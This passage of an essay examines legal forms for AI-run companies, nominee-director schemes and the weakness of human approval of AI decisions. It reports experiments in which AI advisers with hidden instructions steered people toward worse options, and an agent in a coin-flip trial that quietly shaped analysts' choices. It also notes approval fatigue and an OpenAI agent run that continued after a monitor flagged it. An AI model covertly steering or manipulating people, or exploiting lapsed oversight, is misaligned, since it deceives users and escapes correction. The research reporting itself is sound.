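Marcela Pagano, a member of Argentina's lower house, has proposed a rival bill, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* (SIMOSO). It would also allow automated companies and register low-risk firms within 24 working hours. But article 21 would require every automated company to have at least one human living in Argentina who answers for the lawful operation of its software and for its duties to the tax office, workers and consumers.

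If that post stays vacant for more than 30 days, limited liability lapses for debts that arose during the vacancy, and the administrators and owners who allowed the vacancy must pay those debts personally. Suppose the responsible person resigns on March 1, the company's software harms a customer on March 15, and the company appoints nobody until April 20. The wording appears to cover the March 15 debt, even though it arose within the first 30 days. Appointing someone in April restores limited liability only for later debts.

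This penalty is better designed than a small fine because it falls on the people who can fill the post and grows with the damage. However, Article 21 makes the responsible person answerable for the software without giving her the power to inspect it, change it or switch it off. This is a weakness because a company could comply by appointing someone with no influence, and it may also be unfair to the person appointed.

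Other provisions require companies to keep records from which a court can reconstruct important automated decisions, and require those above a certain size or level of risk to insure against harm from their software. A company may also register its most critical systems. If it keeps the entry up to date, courts presume that the responsible person was diligent unless someone proves otherwise. This presumption could be too generous, because a company can describe a dangerous system accurately without making it safer.

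| Proposal | Who must be human? | What does that human decide? | Who pays for harm? | Who can stop the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware AIC | The owner's representative and a contact for the committee | Whatever the owner lets her decide | The AIC; the owner in some cases | The owner, the secretary of state, the committee or a court |
| Argentine government bill: automated company | An administrator, or the person a corporate administrator appoints | Management, at least formally | The company; administrators who are at fault | A court, if the main business is criminal |
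| Argentine government bill: DAO | A legal representative | Acts that software cannot perform | The DAO; the representative for serious breaches | The registry, if owners are not identifiable; a court, if the main business is criminal |
| SIMOSO: automated company | A resident who answers for the software | The bill does not specify | The company, its insurer if it needs one, and the responsible person for her duties | Courts, mainly under existing law |

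### Is a registered AI firm easier to hold responsible?

The sponsors of Delaware's proposal argue that AI agents will do business regardless of the law, so the state should give them a legal form that courts can recognize. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that a legal identity creates "a defined target" for responsibility and damages. Without one, they expect the business to move abroad or onto anonymous networks. Both authors have a stake in the proposal. John Nay founded Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership that is developing the framework. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is the secretary of state who would run the program, and Delaware gets about a third of its revenue from company taxes and fees.

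In a public dispute recounted by The Next Web, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, similarly argued that regulators would find it easier to deal with a named type of company than with unaccountable software. He was replying to the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI. Milei had earlier compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari answered that the company had burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire, and that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia". His main objection was that a company without a clearly accountable human leaves a gap in liability. Suleyman added that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

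A victim is better off with a registered company that has an address and some money than with an anonymous program, as Milei and the Delaware sponsors rightly argue. That is a reason to register AI-run firms, and SIMOSO shows that a state can do so and still require a responsible human. Many AI-run businesses will belong to ordinary companies with human owners, as Andon Market does, so anonymous software is not the only alternative to an AIC. An AIC would have to hold more cash, keep better records and accept closer supervision than an ordinary LLC, but unlike a corporation, it would have no board of humans with a duty to manage it.

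Suleyman's objection only loosely applies to these bills, because they give legal personality to companies, not to the agents that run them. Delaware's draft comes closest to what he opposes, because it treats the agent as a "person" when it acts as manager and binds it to the operating agreement, although the agent still owns nothing.

Harari's gap is real, but part of it has always existed in company law, because limited liability leaves some victims unpaid. The important questions are how large the gap is and who could have prevented the harm. The freight firm described earlier owes $1.6 million more than it has in assets. Under the Argentine government's bill, the customer could also sue a human administrator who had, for example, ignored earlier misrouted shipments. If the firm were a DAO, the customer would have to show serious wrongdoing by the representative herself, and she may have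 had no part in routing freight. Under SIMOSO, the customer could turn to a responsible resident and perhaps an insurer. Few individuals have $1.6 million, so the insurance would probably pay the customer more than the human would.

The responsible human matters more for prevention. If an AI agent has been misrouting freight, for example, she has a reason to ask about it before an expensive shipment leaves. This works only if someone shows her the records and she can stop the agent.

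The Argentine government's bill also leaves a problem of proof. Article 14 makes the company pay for harm that its systems cause, but it sets no rule for deciding what the company knew or intended. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) calls the attribution of intention, liability and evidence the bill's most delicate legal point. Delaware's presumptions address the problem more completely, and Argentina could adopt them without the rest of the AIC.

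### Records the public could not see

Under Delaware's draft, records that applicants and participants give the committee are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. Quinn notes that this raises questions about transparency and accountability. The committee may share the records with other agencies, federal and foreign regulators, and grand juries, and the exemption does not block their disclosure in enforcement cases brought by the state or federal government. Journalists, competitors, and members of the public who suspected that an AIC had harmed them could not get the records through a freedom of information request.

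Some secrecy is reasonable, because few firms would hand over details of their agents if rivals could read them. But the exemption also covers reports of failures, which the public needs more than the agent's design. The committee could publish the failure reports without the trade secrets. The draft allows but does not require it to issue interim reports.

The draft's timetable makes it doubtful that the trial will leave legislators "a full record", as Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say it will. The committee must publish only one report, which is due up to six months after the last test ends. If the state takes the full six months allowed to start the program, the 30-month trial will end when the law expires, 36 months after enactment. The duty to publish the report could then lapse before the deadline unless the legislature extended the law. A required annual report on failures, complaints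 and suspensions would avoid this.

### When is a firm mainly run by AI?

Both Argentine bills define an automated company by its lack of human workers. Andon Market would fall outside both definitions because it needs shop assistants, although an AI agent manages them. A small website that sells advertising automatically might qualify. A firm could perhaps avoid SIMOSO's requirement for a responsible resident by hiring one person for routine work.

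Counting workers also fails to separate firms in which a human makes the decisions from those in which nobody does. Several Chinese cities, including Suzhou and Shanghai, have encouraged "one-person companies", in which a founder uses AI in place of staff, with help such as cheap offices and computing power. Some founders will decide everything important themselves, and others will barely look. (Chinese law gives them some reason to look after the accounts, since a sole shareholder is liable for the company's debts unless she can prove that her property is separate.)

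Delaware's draft uses a better test, which is whether an AI agent manages the firm, but it covers only firms that choose to become AICs. A firm can avoid the committee, the cash requirement and the AIC's $1,000 annual tax by forming an ordinary LLC with a passive owner. The AIC will mainly attract firms that want a state rule waived or clearer liability protection for the owner, while the most reckless operators have little reason to apply. To license all AI-run firms, a state would have to forbid them to trade without a licence and define them in a way that covers firms trying to avoid the requirement.

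A regulator could instead measure the share of decisions made by AI agents, but the result depends on whether it weights decisions by value. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 decisions a month, and people make only the 100 that commit 80% of the money. Agents then make 99% of the firm's decisions by number but 20% by value. They could also raise their share by number by splitting one decision into ten.

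A more practical test might be how much money the agents can commit without a person's approval. A state could require a licence if agents can sign contracts or make payments worth more than $100,000 in a week without approval, across all firms under the same control. That would exempt the advertising website and most small shops, and a regulator could use bank records and the agents' permissions to check whether a firm exceeds the limit. Agents can do harm without spending much, so the state would need a separate licensing rule for activities such as giving medical advice or dismissing workers.

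The regulator would also have to look at the approvals themselves. A firm could stay below the limit on paper by having an employee approve 500 contracts in ten minutes every morning, which would give her about one second for each.

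## How do firms satisfy a human-officer rule in name only?

A firm can satisfy a human-officer rule in name only by registering a real person who leaves the decisions to somebody else. Lawyers call such a person a nominee director, and nominees have long been cheap to hire. Governments have made it harder to register an invented person, but have had much less success finding real people who hold an office without exercising its powers. An AI-run firm could hire a nominee as the human officer the law requires.

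### How the arrangement works

Suppose a man wants to control a company without appearing on its records. He can proceed as follows:

1. He pays a woman to let him register her as the director.
2. She signs a private promise to act only on his instructions.
3. She gives him a general power of attorney, which lets him open bank accounts, sign contracts and collect money in the company's name.
4. She signs a resignation letter and leaves the date blank. He can fill it in to get rid of her, and she may hope to use it to escape blame.
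5. He promises to indemnify her, which means paying any damages or legal costs she incurs.

Reporters at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found companies in the British Virgin Islands using the promise, the power of attorney and the resignation letter (*How the nominee trick works*). The indemnity is the weakest part of the arrangement. UK law voids most promises by a company to cover its directors' breaches of duty. A promise from the owner is worth only what he is able and willing to pay, and he cannot serve a prison sentence for the nominee director.

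Many nominees are lawful. A venture fund that buys a fifth of a company often gets the right to appoint a director, whom people also call a nominee. She may pass on the fund's views, but under English law she must use her own judgment and put the company first if its interests conflict with the fund's. A front has promised in advance not to use her judgment. Both look the same on the public register. (Friendly physicians and plan-stamping engineers are the equivalents of fronts in the licensed professions.)

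### From Sark to Facebook

The best-known trade in nominee directors developed on Sark, a Channel Island with 575 residents. Edwards (1998), in *Review of Financial Regulation in the Crown Dependencies*, estimated that residents held around 15,000 directorships, and that three of them held between 1,600 and 3,000 each. He called these figures broad orders of magnitude, partly because some of the companies might have closed. Someone with 3,000 directorships who worked 2,000 hours a year could spend 40 minutes a year on each company. A pair of nominees cost about £100 a year, and in return the owners got secrecy and a company that counted as resident on Sark, which had no company tax.

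Guernsey, whose financial regulator covers Sark, began licensing professional directors in 2000. Some nominee directors moved abroad and carried on, according to a Guardian investigation that the Guernsey Press (2012) reported. *Secrecy for Sale* (Center for Public Integrity, 2012) says the investigation, a joint project with ICIJ and the BBC, identified 28 nominees who fronted more than 21,500 companies, an average of more than 750 each.

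Other organisers spread the directorships across many people. In Consett, a former steel town in north-east England, at least 429 residents had served as directors of more than 1,000 shell companies, which have no real business of their own. They got £50 in cash and a further £150 a year for forwarding mail, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Tax Research UK's *The scandal of UK company regulation* (2016).

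A more recent fraud got around a rule much like a human-officer rule. Criminals had set up thousands of tiny companies to claim tax incentives, so the UK tax authority limited the incentives to companies with UK directors. The criminals then recruited British people as directors through Facebook. Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use “muppets” to commit corporate fraud* (2025) reproduces a post offering £450 a time, and traces one woman through 23 appointments. She usually resigned within a few months, when the criminals no longer needed her, and somebody living in the Philippines replaced her.

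One person can still hold a large number of company posts in the UK. In December 2025 a minister told Parliament that one individual had 1,008 active appointments as a company officer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Directors* (2025). That person may be doing nothing wrong, since the count could include company secretary posts and dormant subsidiaries.

### Global Shell Games

In a field experiment called Global Shell Games, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily a stranger could buy an untraceable company. They posed as consultants from various countries and emailed 3,773 firms that set up companies for customers. Each email requested a confidential company and asked what identity documents the firm would need. International rules require such firms to identify a company's real owner.

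Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report the results of the first round, which began in 2010:

| Response | Number of approaches | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 4,365 | – |
| Refused the business | 747 | 27% |
| Asked for identity documents | 1,418 | 51% |
| Asked for no identity documents | 616 | 22% |

A customer would have had to approach about 11 firms on average to find one that asked for nothing. The figure was about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD, which had helped write the rules, and more than 25 in offshore centres. Over 40% of the US firms that replied asked for no documents. Firms were barely more careful with customers who should have looked risky.

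Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. The share of all approaches that led to an offer without identity checks rose from 8.7% to 10%. They put little weight on that difference because the two rounds used different pools of firms, but they found no sign that a decade of new rules had helped.

The experiment measured what firms offered and did not follow any real company or director. Its results are still discouraging for human-officer rules. More than a fifth of the firms that replied did not ask for a passport, and asking for one is far easier than finding out whether a director makes decisions.

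### What the countermeasures have achieved

Since 2016, the UK has required companies to name their "people with significant control" in order to expose hidden owners. These include anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes or can appoint or remove directors, according to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026). For years nobody verified the entries, and one listed Jesus Christ, with an address in "Heaven". Tax Policy Associates' *50,000 UK companies fail to declare their beneficial owner* reports that about 50,000 companies declared no such person and that the authorities prosecuted nobody for this in 2022.

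Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that a year after identity verification became compulsory in November 2025, about 90% of live companies had complied and more than 12 million appointments had been verified. Some of the remaining companies may have directors who do not exist. *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, by the software firm Shareflo, counted 33,675 companies in September 2026 that were late with a yearly filing and had at least one director with no sign of verification, though many of those directors may just be disorganised.

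Tax Policy Associates predicted before the checks began that fraudsters would respond by hiring more real people as fronts. The compliance figures cannot show whether this happened, because a front with a genuine passport is counted as compliant.

The Insolvency Service won its first convictions for breaking the identity rules in September 2026, when a court fined three directors between £80 and £307, according to its *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). One of them had taken part in board decisions and signed the accounts, as a real director does, but had not verified her identity. A front director who verified on time but decided nothing would not have committed this offence.

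Most other enforcement concerns paperwork too. In early 2026, courts convicted 360 directors of filing offences and disqualified 23 of them for a combined 70 years (Young, 2026, *360 directors convicted of filing offences in three months, Companies House says*). Disqualification means little to someone who took £50 to sign a form, and it is hard to police. More than 11,000 people are banned from running companies, and CompanyPulse quotes an Insolvency Service director as saying that the agency does not hear of every breach. A banned director can also hire a nominee.

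Caps on directorships target people who hold too many posts to do the work. India allows one person 20 directorships, at most 10 of them in public companies. In 1999, Ireland set a limit of 25 and required certain companies to have a resident director or post a £20,000 bond, according to the Sovereign Group (1999). The UK has no cap. Company Record's *The UK's Missing Director Cap* argues that a cap would mostly catch ordinary corporate groups, and suggests instead that anyone with 50 or more directorships confirm each year that they really direct each company.

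A cap on the number of posts one person may hold would have ended the Sark trade in its old form, but not the one in Consett, where people held fewer than three posts each on average. Under a cap of 20, somebody who wanted fronts for 1,000 companies would need 50 people. Recruiting them at Consett's rate of £50 a person would cost £2,500.

In 2022, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, revised its rules to require countries to do at least one of three things: make nominees disclose that they are nominees and for whom they act, license them, or ban them. Singapore, for example, has since June 2025 barred people from serving as nominee directors as a business unless a registered firm arranges the appointment and judges them fit. Such rules should work better on professionals, who have a business to lose, than on people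 recruited through Facebook, who may not know that they are nominees.

### When an AI agent runs the company

An identity check can confirm that a director exists and is who she claims to be, but not that she decides anything. When a director was a front for someone else, investigators could at least assume that another person was running the business and try to find him. In an AI-run firm there may be no such person, because the owner may have set the agent's goals a year ago and not checked on it since.

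A director does not need to sign away her powers in secret documents if the AI agent already has the firm's bank login and she has never used it. She may have taken the post in good faith and gradually stopped reading what the agent sent her. An investigator would then find no promise of obedience, power of attorney or hidden owner, and everyone on the register could be real, verified and correctly described.

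The disclosure rules have a gap when a nominee takes instructions from AI. FATF defines a nominator as a person or legal entity that issues instructions to a nominee. If all her instructions come from an AI agent, she could say, more or less truthfully, that she has no nominator. A court might well treat the agent's instructions as the owner's, as it could in a shadow-director case. But she has to fill in the disclosure form long before any court considers the question, so the form should also cover instructions from software.

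Private lawsuits are unlikely to stop firms from appointing passive directors. A UK director owes her duty of independent judgment to the company, and the owner who wanted a passive director usually controls whether the company sues. If the company fails, a liquidator takes over that decision, but by then the money has often gone.

### What would show that a director decides?

Edwards listed what a real director should know, including who owns the company, what it does and the state of its finances. An inspector could question an AI-run firm's director on these points without letting her consult the agent. But she could rehearse the answers, so the inspector would want other evidence too.

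| Evidence | What it could reveal | How a firm could fake it | Who could inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | Whether she has time for the work | Spread the posts among more people | Companies House |
| Hours worked | Whether she spends that time on this company | Log her in and leave the screen open | A licensing regulator, tax inspectors |
| Refusals | Whether she ever stops or changes a proposal | Have the agent submit bad proposals for her to reject | A licensing regulator, a liquidator |
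| Access to records and controls | Whether she can find out what is happening and stop it | Grant access that she never uses | A licensing regulator, an auditor, partly the bank |

The number of posts a person holds is the easiest evidence to collect. Verified identities should let Companies House count each person's appointments accurately, as the minister told Parliament. Suppose a woman is the only human director of 60 AI-run companies and works 1,800 hours a year. She can give each company 30 hours a year, or about 35 minutes a week. That might be enough if each company owns one flat, but not if each trades all day.

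An inspector can learn more from what happens after a human officer refuses a decision than from the number of refusals. If an officer blocks a contract in March and resigns in April, the inspector should ask who dated the resignation letter, because the firm may have had her sign it in advance and leave the date blank.

Access is probably the hardest to fake if the inspector tests it in person. He could ask the officer to open last month's largest contract, freeze a payment and suspend the agent while he watches. An officer who is only a front and has never had the passwords would fail within minutes. Passing would show only that she could intervene, so the inspector would also need the system's logs to check whether she had opened earlier contracts before signing them.

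Someone has to carry out these inspections before anything goes wrong. Edwards warned that rules enforced only after complaints are likely to be "honoured in the breach rather than the observance". The UK register lists about 4.5 million companies. Visiting 1% of them a year for half a day each would take 22,500 working days, or roughly 100 full-time inspectors. A regulator could manage with fewer by starting with companies that have large sales, no employees and a director with dozens of other posts.

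### Is a nominal human better than none?

Defenders of human-officer rules can reply that a court can summon even a front, who can hand over records and name whoever hired her. The risk of prosecution may also deter some people from taking the job. SIMOSO's requirement for a responsible human resident in Argentina rests partly on this idea. Some evidence supports it. About 900,000 UK companies have no director in the UK, and Tax Policy Associates' *UK companies with no UK director are 17× more likely to show* (2025) found them 17 times as likely as other companies to show signs of fraud. Tax Policy Associates argues that directors abroad are in practice untouchable. But the comparison does not show that requiring a resident director would prevent much fraud. People who already intend to commit fraud may prefer foreign directors, and the tax-incentive fraudsters found British ones when they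 had to.

A front who is summoned may also know nothing useful. In New Zealand, Lu Zhang was the registered director of a company that had leased a plane caught carrying North Korean weapons. According to *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, a court convicted her on 74 counts of giving a false address and soon discharged her because she clearly knew of no other crime. The director of an AI-run firm might know as little about what its agent had done, though she could probably name the owner and the software supplier.

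English courts have sometimes been much harsher. In *Official Receiver v Vass*, a court disqualified a nominee director from Sark who had held more than 1,000 directorships. In *Lexi Holdings v Luqman* (2009), the Court of Appeal held two inactive directors liable for losses from their brother's fraud, because they knew about his earlier convictions and did nothing to stop him. Such cases are rare, but they give figurehead directors who have heard of them some reason to ask questions.

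A front director also has real legal powers, so owners protect themselves by demanding an undated resignation and a power of attorney from her. Edwards wanted the law to stop directors from escaping their duties through general powers of attorney. If the law also voided undated resignations, owners would find it harder to remove a front who became alarmed. If something alarmed her in time, she could tell the bank to block an AI agent's payments.

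## Do people who approve AI decisions exercise real judgment?

People who approve AI decisions often exercise little judgment, particularly when they handle hundreds of routine requests or see the AI's recommendation before forming their own opinion. They seem to examine bigger proposals more closely. Users of one coding agent, for example, reject 3% of its requests to take a single action but 39% of its plans. Careless approval is also much older than AI agents, as two American scandals show.

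### Cigna's denials and the robo-signers

Cigna, a US health insurer, used a program called PxDx to flag bills for tests or treatments that it did not cover for the patient's diagnosis. A Cigna doctor could then refuse payment. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, which had obtained internal spreadsheets, reported that the company's doctors had refused 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to do fifty claims.

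Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx was simple software for matching codes, not AI. It also said that the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care, and that most patients paid nothing extra. If the codes are enough to decide a claim, 1.2 seconds may be enough for the review, but then the doctor adds nothing to the software's decision. California also requires insurers to investigate claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively. Dave Jones, a former state insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that a review lasting seconds was hard to reconcile with that rule.

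*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that a congressional committee and the Department of Labor opened inquiries. Cigna members also brought a class action in California, according to The Hospitalist. In 2025, a federal judge let part of it proceed.

The other scandal, "robo-signing", followed the US housing crash. In many states a lender must go to court to repossess a home, and someone must swear to the details of the debt. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage signed up to 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute in a full-time job. When homeowners' lawyers questioned him under oath in 2009 and 2010, he admitted he had not checked much of what he swore to. GMAC halted evictions in 23 states. In 2012 five large mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The former head of DocX, a firm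 whose staff had forged signatures on mortgage papers, went to prison.

Many of the borrowers had stopped paying, but Stephan's signature did not help identify those who hadn't. Each of his affidavits and Cigna's denials looked valid on its own. The pace of signing showed that they weren't really being reviewed, and a regulator could have asked about that pace long before reporters and homeowners' lawyers did.

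### Experts who look and still go wrong

Experts who do examine the evidence can still fall into automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group graded 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

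Experience helped, but the best group was still wrong more than half the time. The problem may be worse in real clinics. Nearly a quarter of the suggestions in the experiment were wrong, and a good clinical system would make fewer mistakes, so its users would have less reason to stay alert.

Highly skilled people can also have more to lose from using a computer aid. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used one. Six people are too few to prove much. But the same article describes estate agents whose valuations followed a manipulated asking price as closely as students' valuations did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the agents denied it.

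People may not notice bad advice even when somebody has designed it to mislead them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people rated options before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a secret instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers raised people's preference for worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, but between 79% and 87% of their users in those scenarios called them helpful. An approver's satisfaction with an AI agent is therefore poor evidence that the agent is serving her well.

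### Does adding a human improve the result?

Sign-off might still be worthwhile if a human and an AI together did better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people without it, but on average the pair did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

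The average combines gains and losses that depended on whether the human or the AI was better at the task alone. When the human was better, the pair outperformed the human by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. A plausible explanation is that people who are worse at a task are also worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options, as approvers do.

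Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since come to outperform people at many more tasks. In an early example, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had access to it made little use of its greater accuracy.

This is a strong argument against asking people to second-guess every output, but a weaker one against requiring their sign-off on dangerous decisions. Most of these studies measure something like accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are bad. A reviewer stops 20 of the bad ones and wrongly blocks 38 good ones. Mistakes rise from 50 to 68, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93.2%. But if each bad proposal costs $10,000 and each blocked good one costs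 $500, she prevents $200,000 in losses and causes $19,000. The value of a human veto depends on those costs as well as on who is more often right.

### The trial with the coin flips

Unlike mammogram readings, which have right answers, many decisions reserved for humans have several reasonable ones, so it matters whose preferences settle the outcome. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in a randomized trial with 50 professional analysts, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* Pistillo and colleagues cite the trial in arguing that formal human authorization may not guarantee a human decision.

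The analysts worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate whether an advisory service raised farms' productivity, then recommend expanding or ending it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices of method they faced, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, and another was whether to count each farm equally or weight farms by production.

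In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice, and nobody told the analyst. The agent's hidden instructions required it to argue honestly, not alter the data, and switch to the other option if the evidence clearly supported it.

On the four choices of method, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. This overstates the agent's influence, because a coin flip decided which option it favoured and the analysts would have matched it half the time by luck. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it. If nobody chose an option merely to defy the agent, about 72% of the choices depended on the coin flip, and the other 28% would have been the same either way.

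The agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of the choices. In 39% of the choices, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When an analyst had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been chance (p = 0.069). But the coin flips for the earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This result was exploratory and needs replication. If it holds, reserving only the final decision for a human may leave them with one that earlier choices have largely settled.

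The analysts' own accounts would not have helped an auditor much. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may have been right in a sense, because people can adopt an argument they find convincing, but the trial cannot distinguish analysts who were persuaded from those who just went along.

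The study has other limitations. The agent was instructed to take sides, the study used only one task, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis, and the researchers registered their plan after 17 participants had started. However, agents without instructions to take sides also favor some options. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A thousand analysts using that agent could reach the same conclusion and mistake it for independent agreement.

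The agent was also very useful. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. All 50 analysts in the trial had an agent, so this comparison is probably weaker evidence than the coin flips. Still, taking the agent away to protect the analysts' independence could easily have made their work worse.

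Expertise seemed to help more in a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), in which 20 professionals used an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but finished less of the test. In the coin-flip trial, however, experience did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. Perhaps expertise helps people spot invalid work but protects them less when both options are valid.

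### How often do people approve a coding agent's requests?

Coding agents offer the best data on approval in ordinary work, because by default they have asked for permission many times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026); an earlier Anthropic figure was 93%.

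Many users turn off some or all approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all requests switched off.

Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's finding that people with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approve all of an AI agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This can be a sensible use of attention as long as the agent does nothing irreversible before they notice a problem.

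The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people do use their judgment when a proposal is large enough to be worth reading. However, the rate does not measure safety. A user may reject a sound plan because she has changed her mind about what she wants, and a dangerous command is easier to overlook than a plan for the wrong product.

In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know that approving it had no effect. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated checker, auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

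The human testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. If the testers and auto mode had missed commands for unrelated reasons, the testers would have stopped about 16. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share stopped from 89% with auto mode alone to 89.6%.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and testers in somebody else's practice environment had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Real users might do better, but they would have to do far better to match the checker. The decline over a session is also consistent with the approval data. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for most individual and team users, who no longer approve each action. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

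### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

Before AI agents were common, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee software used in government, such as programs that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. They follow the software's bad advice and override its good advice, and explanations of how it reached its answer do not reliably help.

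Green's more original claim is that policies requiring ineffective oversight do harm. An agency that wants to use a faulty program can defend it by pointing to the human in charge as the safeguard, even though that oversight doesn't protect the public. The human may also take the blame for the program's failures.

Green would require an agency to justify publicly any program in which people oversee AI decisions, and to show evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works, before using the program. An agency that could not do so would have to change the oversight or give up the program. Green does not conclude that agencies should remove the humans.

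The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems can be read as a partial response to this problem. Article 14 requires developers to let overseers understand, override and stop these systems, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and decide not to use the system. Article 26 requires the organisations using the systems to give overseers training, authority and support. But *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act puts too much of the burden on developers, because much of the bias comes from how and where people use a system. An overseer with 400 cases a day would not have time to resist automation bias, even if they knew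 about it.

Article 14 also does not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Green's test would require that measurement. A regulator could accept human oversight as a safeguard only if the organisation had shown, with realistic cases, that its overseers stop a reasonable share of bad decisions. This would answer most of Green's objection without abandoning oversight, though some systems would fail the test and their owners would have to redesign or withdraw them.

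Another reply is that oversight can deter misconduct that no experiment measures. An official may hesitate to feed false data into a system if she knows a colleague might check the result. This is probably true where colleagues sometimes do check, but oversight would have deterred little at GMAC, where an employee signed foreclosure affidavits without verifying them.

### What an approver needs

Time is the easiest condition to check. An organisation can compare how long its approvers take with how long a careful person needs, and 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file. Less extreme targets can also be harmful. Cigna's internal dashboards from early 2022 allowed four minutes to decide whether to approve treatment in advance, according to a ProPublica article reproduced by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. Doctors complained to a colleague that they could not do the job well at that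 speed.

More time helps little if the approver spends it rereading the agent's summary. She needs some information that the agent did not select, such as the original bids in a purchasing decision. She should also write down her own view before seeing the recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that designs of this kind reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. People liked those designs less, which is one reason a firm might drop them. For judgment calls, a firm could also require the agent to present the best case for each option, as the coin-flip trial's results suggest.

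Competence matters most when an approver has to recognise invalid work, but someone who only approves analyses may forget how to do one. A firm can slow this loss by having approvers do some cases from scratch, which also gives it human decisions to compare with the agent's.

An approver must be free to refuse as well, and a formal right to do so is not enough. If each refusal counts against her productivity target, or leaves the firm with no supplier on the day it needs one, she will seldom refuse. Her refusal also has to take effect quickly. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

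### Testing approvers with planted errors

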